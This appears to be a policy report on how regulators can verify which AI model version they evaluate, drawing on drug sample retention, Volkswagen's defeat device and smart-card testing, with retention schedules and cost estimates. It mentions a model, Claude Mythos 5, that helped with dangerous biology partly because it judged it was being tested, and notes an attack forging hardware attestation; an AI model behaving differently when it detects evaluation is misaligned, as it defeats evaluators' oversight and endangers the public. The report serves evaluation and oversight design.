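*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a small working version. The developer and the evaluator first check that the protected area is running software they both trust. The developer then loads the encrypted model, and the evaluator loads the encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's material. The processor calculates the hashes of both, runs the test and signs a record linking those hashes to the score. When the developer later offers the model to users, another protected area can check the model's hash and run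 it only if it matches. This also prevents honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version.

The same design could help verify how a variant was made. If the developer compresses the model inside the protected area, the processor can sign a record that includes both models' hashes and states that this process produced the compressed model from the original. Schnabl and colleagues think this preparation step could include fine-tuning. A developer could then prove that it made the helpful-only version from the released model with a particular training program, but not that the program removed the refusals without damaging other abilities.

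The prototype was far too slow for a leading model. It ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors, which cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a graphics chip. Most of that difference came from the processors rather than the protection. When Cai and colleagues ran a model of similar size on a graphics chip with built-in protection, it lost less than 3% of its speed while handling 64 requests at once. But Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that this kind of protection could not extend across several chips, which the largest models need.

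The protection is also weaker against whoever owns the machine. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted the secret keys by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory. With those keys, an attacker could run a model with no protection and still produce a valid-looking attestation for Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access, which a developer has to its own data centre. If deliberate deception is a serious concern, the evaluator should run the model on machines the developer doesn't control.

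Regulators could reasonably require hashes and sealed copies for every model that external evaluators must test. They could also reasonably require a comparison of answers whenever the evaluator can't see which file is running. They should not require attestation for the largest models until someone has shown that it works at that size.

### A retention schedule for one model

Suppose a developer pretrains a model for 100 days and post-trains it for eight weeks, saving one checkpoint a day. The last of the 156 checkpoints becomes the released model. Post-training has three stages, which end in weeks three, six and eight. External evaluators test the checkpoint from the end of week six, a helpful-only version and the release candidate.

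No study establishes how long a developer should keep each of these, so the periods below are judgements. "Withdrawal" is the date when the developer stops both offering the model and using it internally.

| What the developer keeps | Number | Keep until |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, with its filters and software | 1 | Five years after withdrawal |
| Week-six checkpoint that evaluators tested | 1 | Five years after withdrawal |
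| Helpful-only version | 1 | Withdrawal |
| Base model and week-three checkpoint | 2 | Withdrawal |
| Every tenth day of pretraining and the other weekly checkpoints | 14 | One year after release |
| All other daily checkpoints | 138 | 90 days after release |

The longest retention periods apply to the versions that a court or regulator would most need to examine. The helpful-only version has a shorter period because it would be the most dangerous if stolen. After deleting it, the developer should keep its hash and the instructions for making it. The developer could then use the instructions to make a similar version from the released model if necessary.

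The weekly checkpoints let investigators find out when a behaviour appeared. If the released model has it and the base model doesn't, they can start with the checkpoint from week four and halve the remaining period each time. Three tests are then enough to find the week it appeared. If the behaviour comes and goes, this method fails and they have to test every checkpoint. The developer should also keep its training settings and a record of the data it used each week. Without those, investigators could still examine a checkpoint, but the developer couldn't repeat the training that followed it.

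The developer should store the weights, encrypted and in two places, while the regulator holds only the hashes. Giving the regulator its own copies would create another target for thieves, and it has little need for them because the hashes would reveal any alteration. The hashes wouldn't prevent the developer from losing a copy, so an inspector should occasionally choose one and ask the developer to load it. Before release, the developer should name an organisation to take over the copies if the developer goes out of business.

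When a retention period ends, the developer may delete the copy and record the date, unless an investigation is open. If someone reports a serious incident, the regulator should be able to suspend deletion of every surviving checkpoint of that model until it decides which ones it needs. The developer should also be able to request permission to delete a version early, for example after a break-in that makes continued storage unsafe.

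## What drug regulation requires of companies

Drug companies already face versions of all three duties. They make some products only for trials, the laboratories they hire must keep samples of what they tested, and generic manufacturers can sue a brand-name company that won't sell them samples. These precedents are a good argument for keeping the AI models that evaluators tested and a reasonable one for sharing versions that already exist. They are a weak argument for requiring a developer to train a second model from scratch, because the extra products in a drug trial usually cost little to make.

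### Products made only for a trial

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States (the sponsor) normally has to use well-controlled trials to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. In a controlled trial, some patients get something other than the new drug, so that researchers can separate its effect from recoveries that would have happened anyway. For these patients, the sponsor often makes a placebo, which looks like the drug but has no active ingredient.

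If a good treatment already exists, the sponsor may compare its drug with that treatment instead. It buys the rival product and disguises it, for example by hiding the tablet inside a plain capsule, so that neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which. The FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024) advises sponsors to keep the batch number and expiry date with any product they repackage, so that inspectors can still identify it. Sponsors also make their own drug in several strengths to find the best dose, and some of those strengths never go on sale.

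The sponsor pays for all of this, but no general rule requires it to make a placebo. FDA regulations allow several kinds of comparison, including a placebo, a different dose, another treatment and sometimes the records of earlier patients. A sponsor that can't offer a convincing comparison doesn't get approval. An AI regulator could copy this approach by specifying what a developer has to show and letting the developer choose which model version to use to show it.

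The sponsor also designs the trial, although the FDA reviews the plan and can stop a trial it considers unsafe. Doctors at hospitals and clinics run the trial, often through a contract research organisation, a company that sponsors hire to conduct trials. FDA inspectors then visit the sites and check the records. Drug regulation therefore relies much more on blinding, record-keeping and inspection than on independent testers.

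Drug regulation comes closest to requiring companies to create new versions of a product in its rules on children's medicines. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA can ask a company to study a drug in children using "appropriate formulations for each age group". For small children, that may mean developing a liquid version of a tablet. A company that agrees and completes the studies gets six more months of protection from generic competition. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 requires many such studies, but the FDA can waive them for an age group if the company has made reasonable attempts to produce a suitable formulation and failed. These rules are a useful precedent for requiring a new version when the existing one is unsuitable for testing. However, a drug company can often sell the children's version afterwards, while an AI developer earns nothing from a model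 variant made only for evaluation.

### How generic companies cheated

The maker of a generic drug has to show bioequivalence instead of repeating the original trials. Bioequivalence means that the copy delivers the same amount of active ingredient into the blood at about the same speed as the brand-name drug. A laboratory usually gives both products to volunteers and compares the drug levels in their blood. In the 1980s, the generic company supplied the laboratory with its capsules, and a few companies ensured a match by filling them with the brand-name drug.

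In 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Admits Giving FDA Wrong Drug* reported that Vitarine Pharmaceuticals had substituted Dyazide, SmithKline's blood-pressure drug, for its own generic version in a study. Representative John Dingell, whose subcommittee was investigating the industry, said the FDA had approved the generic on the basis of that study, in which SmithKline's product "was compared to itself". Vitarine had disguised Dyazide in much the same way that honest sponsors disguise a rival drug in a blinded trial.

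Bolar Pharmaceutical also submitted disguised Dyazide. PharmaKinetics, a contract laboratory, tested it in late 1986, and the FDA approved Bolar's generic in August 1987. *PharmaKinetics Former Chief Scientist Perkal Pleads Guilty*, an article in the drug industry trade publication Pink Sheet, recounts what prosecutors later told the court. On 23 June 1989, after hearing about Vitarine, the laboratory's chief scientist, Mark Perkal, examined the capsules it had kept from Bolar's study. Their colour was closer to SmithKline's Dyazide than to Bolar's generic.

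Four days later, two Bolar executives came to the laboratory in Baltimore, admitted the substitution and asked to replace the capsules before the FDA collected them. Perkal refused several times. The executives threatened to withdraw future business, leave past bills unpaid and bring the laboratory down with them. Perkal flew to New York with them to consult a rabbi, and then agreed. One executive switched the capsules on 28 June, and FDA investigators collected them on 30 June.

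Bolar's drug had sales of $140 million before its withdrawal in January 1990, according to prosecutors quoted in the Roanoke Times' *Drug Firm Said to Give FDA False Test Product* (1991). Bolar pleaded guilty in 1991 to 21 violations, paid $10 million in fines and agreed to withdraw nearly all its FDA-approved generics, according to the Department of Justice's *Circa Pharmaceuticals Pays U.S. $2.7 Million to Resolve Liability* (1996). Perkal and PharmaKinetics pleaded guilty to obstructing justice. Congress passed the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*, which allows the government to bar offenders from the approval process.

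PharmaKinetics had done better in 1982, when it refused to test some tablets because it suspected that Bolar had sent the brand-name antipsychotic Mellaril instead of a generic. Bolar then supplied tablets that looked genuine, and testing went ahead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*, the FDA found the laboratory's letter to Bolar only seven years later, during its investigation. If the laboratory had also written to the FDA, the agency might have started checking Bolar's samples long before the Dyazide study. An AI evaluator that suspects it has the wrong model should tell the regulator as well as the developer.

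Substitution may have been rare. In November 1989, the FDA's commissioner said the agency had found one case of fraud in the first 500 samples it analysed (Los Angeles Times, 1989). But this check would have missed any company that replaced its samples beforehand, as Bolar did.

### The duty to keep samples

The FDA issued an interim rule on reserve samples in November 1990 and a final one in April 1993. The idea was older than the Bolar case. Pink Sheet traced it to a 1988 task force that wanted better ways to investigate reports of generic drugs failing to work. By 1993, the FDA was also giving fraud as a main reason. Its *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993) says the agency had caught sponsors supplying disguised brand-name products in several instances.

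The regulations, 21 CFR 320.38 and 320.63, apply to bioequivalence studies and to certain studies of bioavailability (how much of a drug reaches the blood and how quickly). They don't cover every clinical trial. The table combines them with the FDA's 2024 guidance. The agency issued most of that guidance as a draft, but the part on quantities took effect immediately.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
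| Who chooses the samples? | The testing site, at random, from each shipment and normally before the study starts |
| How many? | By regulation, enough to run all the manufacturer's batch-release tests five times; in practice, the FDA generally accepts 30 single-dose or 3 multi-dose units of each product |
| How long must the site keep them? | Five years after approval, or after the study ends if the FDA doesn't approve the drug |
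| Where? | At the testing site or with an independent storage company |
| What if a site keeps none? | The FDA may exclude that site's data, and the sponsor may have to repeat the study |

The totals can be higher in a large study because each site should keep at least one unit from every shipment. Ten sites that each receive five shipments would keep at least 50 units of each product. If the study includes a placebo, the sites keep samples of that too.

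Drug companies argued that the sponsor was the natural party to store the reserve samples. The FDA refused because the sponsor could then swap them. A sponsor may keep the samples only if it ran the study itself. A contract laboratory that closes must send its samples to an independent third party, not back to the sponsor. In 2024, the FDA reported that its inspectors still frequently found no reserve samples at testing sites, and that in many cases the sites had returned them to the sponsor.

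In 1993, the FDA estimated that the requirement would cost about $100,000 a year in total for some 360 applications, or roughly $280 each, nearly all of it for the extra medicine. Companies objected that many drugs would deteriorate within five years. The FDA replied that it mainly needed to identify the product, and that it could still do so from the fillers and binders after the drug had deteriorated.

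An AI model's weights don't deteriorate, and testers can reuse the same file indefinitely. In those respects, the case for keeping a tested model is stronger than the case for keeping capsules, although thieves have much more reason to steal weights. The precedent covers only what the testers examined. A sponsor doesn't have to keep every formulation it tried, so drug law offers little support for keeping all of a developer's checkpoints.

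The FDA keeps drug samples away from sponsors because that is the only way to stop them from swapping the capsules. But AI developers can safely store their own sealed copies of model weights, since an evaluator that recorded the hash before testing would notice a swap. Neither safeguard would have prevented Bolar's original fraud, because the laboratory received the wrong product at the start. Catching that kind of fraud requires someone to compare the tested product with the one on sale, which for a released model means comparing hashes.

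### Making a company sell samples to its competitors

Generic companies also need the brand-name drug for their comparisons. They can usually buy it from a wholesaler, but some brand-name companies allegedly restricted distribution to keep it from them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices*, one method was to invoke the safety programmes that the FDA requires for certain risky drugs.

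The CREATES Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, lets a generic drug company sue a brand-name company for samples. The generic company must first send a written request to a named officer of the brand-name company, which then has 31 days to deliver. The price must be nondiscriminatory and no higher than the drug's wholesale acquisition cost, roughly the list price to wholesalers before discounts. The brand-name company can't attach other conditions, and the generic company decides how much it needs for testing.

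If the generic company wins, the court orders the sale and makes the brand-name company pay the generic company's legal costs. If the brand-name company had no legitimate business reason for the delay, the court also awards the generic company enough money to deter such conduct, up to everything the brand-name company earned from the drug during the delay. The brand-name company therefore has little to gain by stalling, whereas a fixed fine could be smaller than the profit from keeping a competitor out for another year.

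For a drug with one of the stricter safety programmes, the generic company first needs the FDA's authorisation. The U.S. Code gives the agency 120 days to grant it if the company meets certain conditions, such as offering any people it tests the drug on protections comparable to those of the safety programme. If the generic company mishandles the drug, the brand-name company isn't liable. Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reported that the FDA had issued 60 authorisations and denied two.

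A regulator could use the same arrangement for helpful-only versions by deciding which evaluators can handle them safely. The developer could then no longer refuse on the grounds that the version is dangerous. In return, it would not be responsible for an approved evaluator's carelessness. The price rule would be harder to apply because helpful-only versions aren't sold and so have no list price.

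The CREATES Act doesn't require a brand-name company to restart production of a drug. The company has a defence if, when the request arrived, neither it nor its distributors were making or marketing the drug and none of them had stock to supply. For AI, the Act is therefore a precedent for requiring developers to share what exists, much like the "if it exists" clause in the EU's Code of Practice, but not for requiring them to create something new.

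There is little evidence of how well the CREATES Act works. Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva's Drug Supply Request Reflects Power Of CREATES Act* describes one case, in which Teva dropped a lawsuit against Amicus Therapeutics after Amicus agreed to supply its Fabry disease drug. But Cox points out in *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics* that almost no information is available about how many requests companies make or how long they wait. Legislators who adopted a similar duty for AI could avoid this problem by requiring developers to report each request and its outcome to the regulator.

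### What companies pay the FDA

Sponsors pay for their own trials and pay the FDA to review the results. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data and half that for one that doesn't. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each approved prescription drug, with some exceptions. A generic application costs $375,684, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. A small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first new-drug application.

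The prescription-drug fees that companies pay the FDA go mostly to staff. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that the agency spent $1.36 billion in fees on reviewing drugs that year, including $972 million on payroll. It spent another $399 million from public funds, so companies paid for about 77% of the work.

The FDA describes the payments as "not a fee for service". It pools them, and a sponsor can't choose its reviewer or take its money elsewhere after a bad result. The laboratory PharmaKinetics had no such protection when Bolar threatened to withdraw its business. An AI evaluator that depends on contracts with the developers it tests is in a similar position.

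Pooling companies' fees doesn't remove the FDA's dependence on the industry as a whole. Congress limited that dependence by allowing the FDA to collect fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on drug review ($288 million in 2025). A pool would give an AI regulator less protection, because there are only a handful of leading developers and each would contribute a large share.

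### Modified crops and their unmodified parents

European food law offers a closer parallel to a data-ablated model than the placebo does. A maize plant with an added gene may differ from ordinary maize in ways nobody intended. The best way to detect such differences is to grow it beside a plant that is as similar as possible but lacks the gene.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) requires a company that wants to sell a genetically modified food to compare it with its "conventional counterpart", a similar food made without genetic modification. For crops, a later regulation, 503/2013, requires the company to grow the modified crop and its counterpart together in field trials at several sites. The company also grows other ordinary varieties to show how much the crop varies naturally. An AI developer similarly needs to train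 models with several random seeds to show how much they vary by chance.

The company must also supply control samples, which laboratories need to detect the modified crop in food. The positive sample is the modified organism or its genetic material, and the negative sample is the unmodified parent organism. An EU reference laboratory stores the samples and distributes them to other laboratories. For AI, the equivalent is the trusted copy that an evaluator uses to check which model it is testing.

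The comparison is practical because the company started with an unmodified plant and can grow more of it. An AI developer is in the same position only if it added the data late in training and kept the checkpoint from just before. Otherwise, it has no unmodified model to compare against. Food law is therefore a precedent for requiring a comparison with an earlier checkpoint, but it offers little guidance on whether a developer should have to repeat a full training run.

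### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A placebo may contain little more than lactose or starch, and the expensive part of a trial is recruiting, treating and monitoring the patients. Testing a data-ablated model is fairly cheap, but making a full-size one costs about as much as making the original. Drug regulators do make companies spend heavily on testing, so expense alone isn't a decisive objection to a duty to create special versions. But they don't make a sponsor develop a second drug just to compare it with the first. A helpful-only version is closer to a placebo, because a developer can make one by training an existing model a little further.

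Another difference is that patients normally take the same drug that the company tested, while a helpful-only version deliberately differs from the model on sale. Drug companies face a similar problem when they change a drug's formulation after the main trials. The FDA explained in 1993 that they may then have to run a bioequivalence study comparing the new formulation with the old one. A similar check for AI is to give the helpful-only and released versions the same harmless tests.

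A capsule acts the same way whether or not it is part of a trial. Sponsors blind trials because patients who know they have the real drug may report feeling better, and doctors who know may judge them more generously. An AI model can itself react to signs of a test, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. Claude Mythos 5, for example, justified helping with dangerous biology partly because it thought it was being evaluated. Rerunning the tests on a sealed copy wouldn't solve this, because the model could recognise the second test as easily as the first. Evaluators need tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use, which drug regulators have never had to design.

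## What vehicle approval requires of manufacturers

Carmakers must supply vehicles for testing before they can sell a new type of car in the European Union, which makes vehicle law a direct precedent for a duty to share models. That duty did not stop Volkswagen from selling diesel cars for years that passed their official tests and then broke the legal emissions limits on the road. A regulator therefore has to test what customers buy as well as what the manufacturer supplies, and has to use some tests that the product won't detect. Smart-card security is a closer precedent for helpful-only versions, because evaluators can work on cards whose protections the developer has relaxed.

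### EU type approval, step by step

In the EU, an authority approves a type of vehicle under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), and the manufacturer can then build and sell many vehicles of that type. The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state and sends it a folder of drawings, data and other technical information. The manufacturer must also declare that it hasn't applied to any other authority for the same type and that none has refused to approve that type, so it can't try one country after another until it finds a lenient one.

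A technical service, a laboratory designated by the authority, then carries out the tests. Under Article 30, the manufacturer must supply the vehicles or parts that the tests require, and these must be "representative of the type to be approved". Where a test allows a range of settings, the laboratory may choose any value in the range, which makes it harder to prepare a vehicle for one setting.

Article 25 gives the authority and the laboratory "access to the software and algorithms of the vehicle" and lets them decide how much access they need. The rule is stronger than its equivalent for AI models, which requires the European Commission's access to be appropriate to the objectives of its evaluation.

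If the vehicle type passes, the authority issues a certificate. The authority must then check that the factory is still making the approved type, by testing samples at least once every three years unless a more specific rule sets another interval. This check would take almost no effort for an AI model, because copies of the weights are identical and a hash reveals any change.

Under Article 32, the fees for all this "shall be levied on the manufacturers who have applied". Member states must also provide enough money for checks on vehicles already on the market, and may recover it from manufacturers through further fees.

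### Two American systems

The United States uses one system for emissions and another for crash safety. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies emissions, and a manufacturer needs a new certificate for each model year. The manufacturer does most of the testing itself, on vehicles it has prepared for the purpose, and sends the agency the results. The EPA can require the manufacturer to supply vehicles for repeat tests in the agency's own laboratory. Manufacturers pay fees, which the Clean Air Act allows the EPA to set to cover its reasonable costs.

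Car manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and no agency approves the cars' crash protection before they go on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys some cars from dealers and tests them, and it can order a recall if they fail.

Under self-certification, the manufacturer can sell a car without waiting for an agency's decision. It also can't specially prepare the car that the agency tests, because it doesn't know which one the agency will buy. But the public pays for the cars that the agency destroys in testing, so the agency can check only some models, and people may already be driving a dangerous model when it fails a test.

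The EPA and the EU's authorities can find a problem before anyone buys the car, largely at the manufacturer's expense. However, they start with a vehicle that the manufacturer chose and may have built or tuned more carefully than the ones it sells. A helpful-only version always carries this risk because only the developer can supply it. An AI regulator can buy access to the released model like any other customer, as the road safety agency does with cars.

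### The Volkswagen case

Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and made them less effective in normal driving. On the road, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The Clean Air Act already prohibited this kind of software, which is called a defeat device.

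The researchers who exposed the problem had set out to show that diesel cars could be clean. European researchers had found that diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the EU limit on certain roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, hoped that testing diesels sold in the United States would persuade European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. It hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to a conference presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

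In the spring of 2013, Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three used diesel vehicles with portable measuring equipment and drove them on highways, in cities and in the hills of California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. They also drove the second car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit.

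California's air regulator tested the same two cars in its laboratory, using the official test cycle. Both passed, emitting about half the permitted amount or less. Ordinary driving conditions couldn't readily explain why the cars emitted more on the road. Engines usually emit more nitrogen oxides after a cold start, which the laboratory test included, while the road tests began with warm engines.

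WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that both cars were Volkswagens. The third vehicle stayed within the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold in the hills, so a high reading on the road doesn't prove that a manufacturer cheated. Thompson and colleagues also warned against generalising from three vehicles. Their results gave regulators a reason to investigate but did not show what was causing the emissions.

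Volkswagen at first denied using a defeat device. It announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but the affected cars still emitted too much afterwards. The company admitted to using the device in September 2015, after regulators had made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA then refused the certificates, which halted sales of those cars. An agency that relies on self-certification could not halt sales this way, because it issues no certificates.

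In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. One of the felonies was obstruction of justice, for destroying documents. This is a good reason to let an AI regulator suspend the deletion of checkpoints as soon as it opens an investigation.

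### What regulators changed afterwards

Since defeat devices were already illegal, regulators mainly changed how they looked for them. On 25 September 2015, a week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to tell manufacturers that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its own testing. It declined to say what the extra tests would be.

The EU added an on-road emissions test to the approval of new types of car from September 2017. The Volkswagen emissions scandal probably made the change easier to adopt, but a working group was already preparing such a test in October 2014, when the ICCT (2014) published results from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips.

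Regulation 2018/858 replaced the EU's older approval law and put much more emphasis on checking vehicles after approval. Each member state must now run at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles it registers, with a minimum of five. A country that registers two million must run at least 50 tests, ten of them on emissions. The authority that runs these tests must work independently of the one that grants approvals.

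The Commission must also run its own tests. It can choose production vehicles, which the manufacturer has to supply in return for fair compensation, or borrow registered vehicles from owners who agree. If it hires a laboratory, it can't use the one that did the original approval tests. Manufacturers also have to give qualified third parties the settings needed to reproduce those tests, which makes it easier for outsiders to test vehicles independently, as the West Virginia team did.

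The Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules. The maximum fine for 590,000 vehicles, the number Volkswagen sold in the United States, would be €17.7 billion.

### Why a regulator needs two samples and an unfamiliar test

If regulators had bought their own Volkswagens instead of relying on vehicles from the manufacturer, the cars would still have passed the official test, because the software was in every car. The two used Volkswagens did pass it in California's laboratory. Buying an ordinary car protects a regulator against a specially prepared sample, but to catch a product that detects the official test, the regulator has to test it in a way it doesn't detect.

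The regulator still needs the supplied sample, because it lets the regulator act before the public is exposed. For AI, the regulator would otherwise have to make a helpful-only version itself. After release, the regulator should buy ordinary access to the model through an account that the developer can't trace to the regulator, and compare the results with those from the copy of the released model that the developer supplied for testing. It should give at least some of this work to a different evaluator, as the Commission does with laboratories.

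A manufacturer can do little to change a car after the regulator buys it, but an AI model usually stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still change it. A regulator that buys access to a model should therefore also run the checks of model identity described earlier. Open-weight models don't have this problem, because the regulator can download the same file as everyone else.

The EU's ban on cheating would also need different wording for AI. Article 13 prohibits manufacturers from designing vehicles with "strategies or other means that alter the performance exhibited during test procedures" if the vehicles then break the rules in normal use. Somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software that recognised the test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its developer could then truthfully say that it had not designed the model to do so.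 An AI regulator should require developers to look for differences between how a model behaves in tests and in ordinary use, and to report them whatever the cause.

Access to the software also helps evaluators less with AI than with cars. An engineer who reads a car's code can in principle find the instruction that turns down the emissions controls. Nobody can yet read a model's weights that way, so evaluators have to rely much more on testing.

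### Open samples in smart-card testing

The chip in a bank card or passport holds secret keys that a thief who has the chip should not be able to extract. To get a security certificate, the developer has a specialist laboratory attack the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. Herbst (2024) notes in *Implementation Attacks on High-Security Devices* that laboratories receive specially prepared samples more often when the product needs high security.

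The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which European certification bodies use as guidance, describes two kinds of special sample. An "open sample" lets the laboratory run its own test software on the chip without some of the finished product's protections. With a "sample with known secrets", the laboratory knows or chooses a key or PIN, so it can tell immediately whether an attack has recovered the right one.

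Suppose a laboratory wants to extract a chip's key by disturbing the chip with a laser. The laboratory has to find the right spot, moment and strength, and the finished card may permanently disable itself when it detects an attack. On an open sample, the laboratory can search for weak spots quickly without destroying hundreds of cards. It then tries the attack on the finished product.

This help makes the attack look easier than it would be for a criminal, so the laboratory has to adjust the result. It scores each attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and number of cards it takes, with higher scores for harder attacks. It calculates one score for what it actually did, with extra points for using the open sample, and another for what it estimates an attacker would need without one. The lower score normally counts.

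The example in the table is invented, but its points come from *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), in the version published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Factor | With the open sample | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the attack | Under a month: 3 | Over a month: 5 |
| Skill | Expert: 5 | Multiple experts: 7 |
| Inside knowledge | Restricted: 2 | Restricted: 2 |
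| Cards used | Under 10: 0 | Over 100: 3 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 3 |
| Open sample | Closely guarded: 5 | None: 0 |
| Repeating the attack on another card | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 28 | 30 |

The final score is 28, so the card resists attackers of "moderate" ability. If the laboratory had ignored the help it received, the score would have been 23 and the card would have dropped to a lower level. As an exception, the laboratory discards the result it got with the open sample if the attack is impractical without the sample, the sample isn't publicly available, and the developer formally states that users can't reach the same function on a finished card.

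The extra points depend on how well the developer protects its open samples, because a criminal might steal one or get one from an insider. A sample that anyone can obtain adds nothing, one that the developer supplies under a confidentiality agreement adds 2 points, a closely guarded one adds 5, and one that never leaves the developer adds 9. Poor protection can therefore worsen the product's rating.

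AI evaluators could treat helpful-only versions similarly. If such a version gives dangerous help, the evaluator should estimate how hard it would be to get the same help from the released model, for example with a jailbreak, and how hard it would be to steal the helpful-only version or make another one. The risk depends on whichever route is easier, and for an open-weight model the second may be quite easy.

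The smart-card guidance supports a narrower duty than supplying every variant on request. Under ENISA's version, the laboratory must explain which attack it plans to test and why it needs an open sample, and the developer and certification body must agree. Routine requests for open samples should be rejected. This rule would be too restrictive for helpful-only versions, because a model's refusals predictably affect many tests of dangerous abilities, but it is sensible for more unusual variants.

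The guidance also rules out changing the chip's hardware for an evaluation. A different chip might not represent the real product, and the cost of making one just for testing would be hard to justify. Both objections apply to a full-size data-ablated model. A helpful-only version is more like an open sample, because the developer removes a protection from something it already has.

### Pass marks and the pace of change

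The two Volkswagens in the West Virginia study had to meet a limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. A manufacturer can dispute how a laboratory measured its car, but not the limit itself. AI has few such limits. OpenAI set its own warning lines for Astra's biology tests, and Anthropic relied partly on expert judgement when it decided that Mythos 5.1 fell below its higher danger threshold. A regulator that obtains a helpful-only version could still spend months arguing with the developer about what a score means, unless it has specified beforehand which results require action.

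Even vehicle law leaves some room for judgement. An EU authority must refuse to approve a vehicle type that meets every technical requirement if it presents a serious risk to safety. An AI regulator would have to use a power like this much more often, and courts would probably examine its reasons more closely than they would a refusal based on a failed emissions test.

An approved type of car can also stay much the same for years. The EU authority must review it seven years after the last update to its file, but doesn't have to repeat the tests. If the manufacturer changes something in the file before then, it must inform the authority, which decides whether to amend the documents, order new tests or require a new application.

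AI developers can change a model within weeks, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. An authority that reviewed every change individually would soon fall behind, so it would have to decide in advance which changes require a new helpful-only version. Further training that improves the model's scores in biology or cybersecurity should require one, while a change to the filters should only require new tests of the released model.

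## What the versions cost and who should pay

A developer could store fifty old checkpoints of a very large model for five years for less than $2 million. Making a helpful-only version would probably cost a few million dollars, and repeating the full training run without selected data would cost hundreds of millions. Developers should usually pay for the versions, but a levy on large developers should fund the evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is testing.

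The estimates below are for a model with one trillion weights that took 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. They leave out security, delay and the evaluators' own time.

| What the developer provides | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Fifty checkpoints for five years, weights only, two copies | $13,000 to $224,000 |
| The same, with the data needed to resume training | $94,000 to $1.6 million |
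| Helpful-only version | $1 million to $9 million |
| Set of 18 proxy models | $9 million to $41 million |
| Full-size data-ablated model | $139 million to $610 million |

### Storing checkpoints

At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes, so fifty take up 100. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists about 2 cents a month per gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) for standard storage and about 0.12 cents for archive storage, which suits rarely opened files. At those prices, storing one copy of all fifty checkpoints for five years would cost about $112,000 in standard storage or $6,700 in archive storage.

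To resume training from a checkpoint, the developer also needs a record of how the training program has been adjusting each weight. A common set-up stores three more four-byte numbers per weight, which increases each checkpoint to 14 terabytes and makes storage seven times as expensive.

The retention schedule suggested earlier would cost less because the developer could delete most of its 157 versions 90 days after release. If the developer withdrew the model after two years, keeping one copy of everything on the schedule, including the data for resuming training, would cost about $214,000 in standard storage. Archive storage is cheaper but has extra charges. AWS's *Amazon S3* page, for example, lists a retrieval fee and, for one archive class, a minimum charge of 180 days' storage, twice as long as the developer would need to keep most of the daily checkpoints.

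Guarding the files probably costs more than storing them. There is little public information about this, but two full-time security staff at an assumed $50,000 a month each would cost $6 million over five years. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must already encrypt unreleased weights, register every device that holds them and restrict physical access to the machines. Keeping a few more checkpoints would therefore cost them much less than it would cost a company without these protections.

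### Making and running a helpful-only version

Developers don't normally publish what a helpful-only version costs to make, so any estimate depends on guesses about computing and staff time. Suppose training the refusals away takes between 0.1% and 1% of the operations used to train the model. Much of this would be reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the training program rewards the better ones. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips doing this work reach only 5% to 20% of their peak speed.

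At 10% of peak speed, the work would take between 280,000 and 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals in mid-October, so computing would cost between $0.8 million and $7.7 million. Staff time of one to twenty person-months, at $50,000 a month, would add $50,000 to $1 million.

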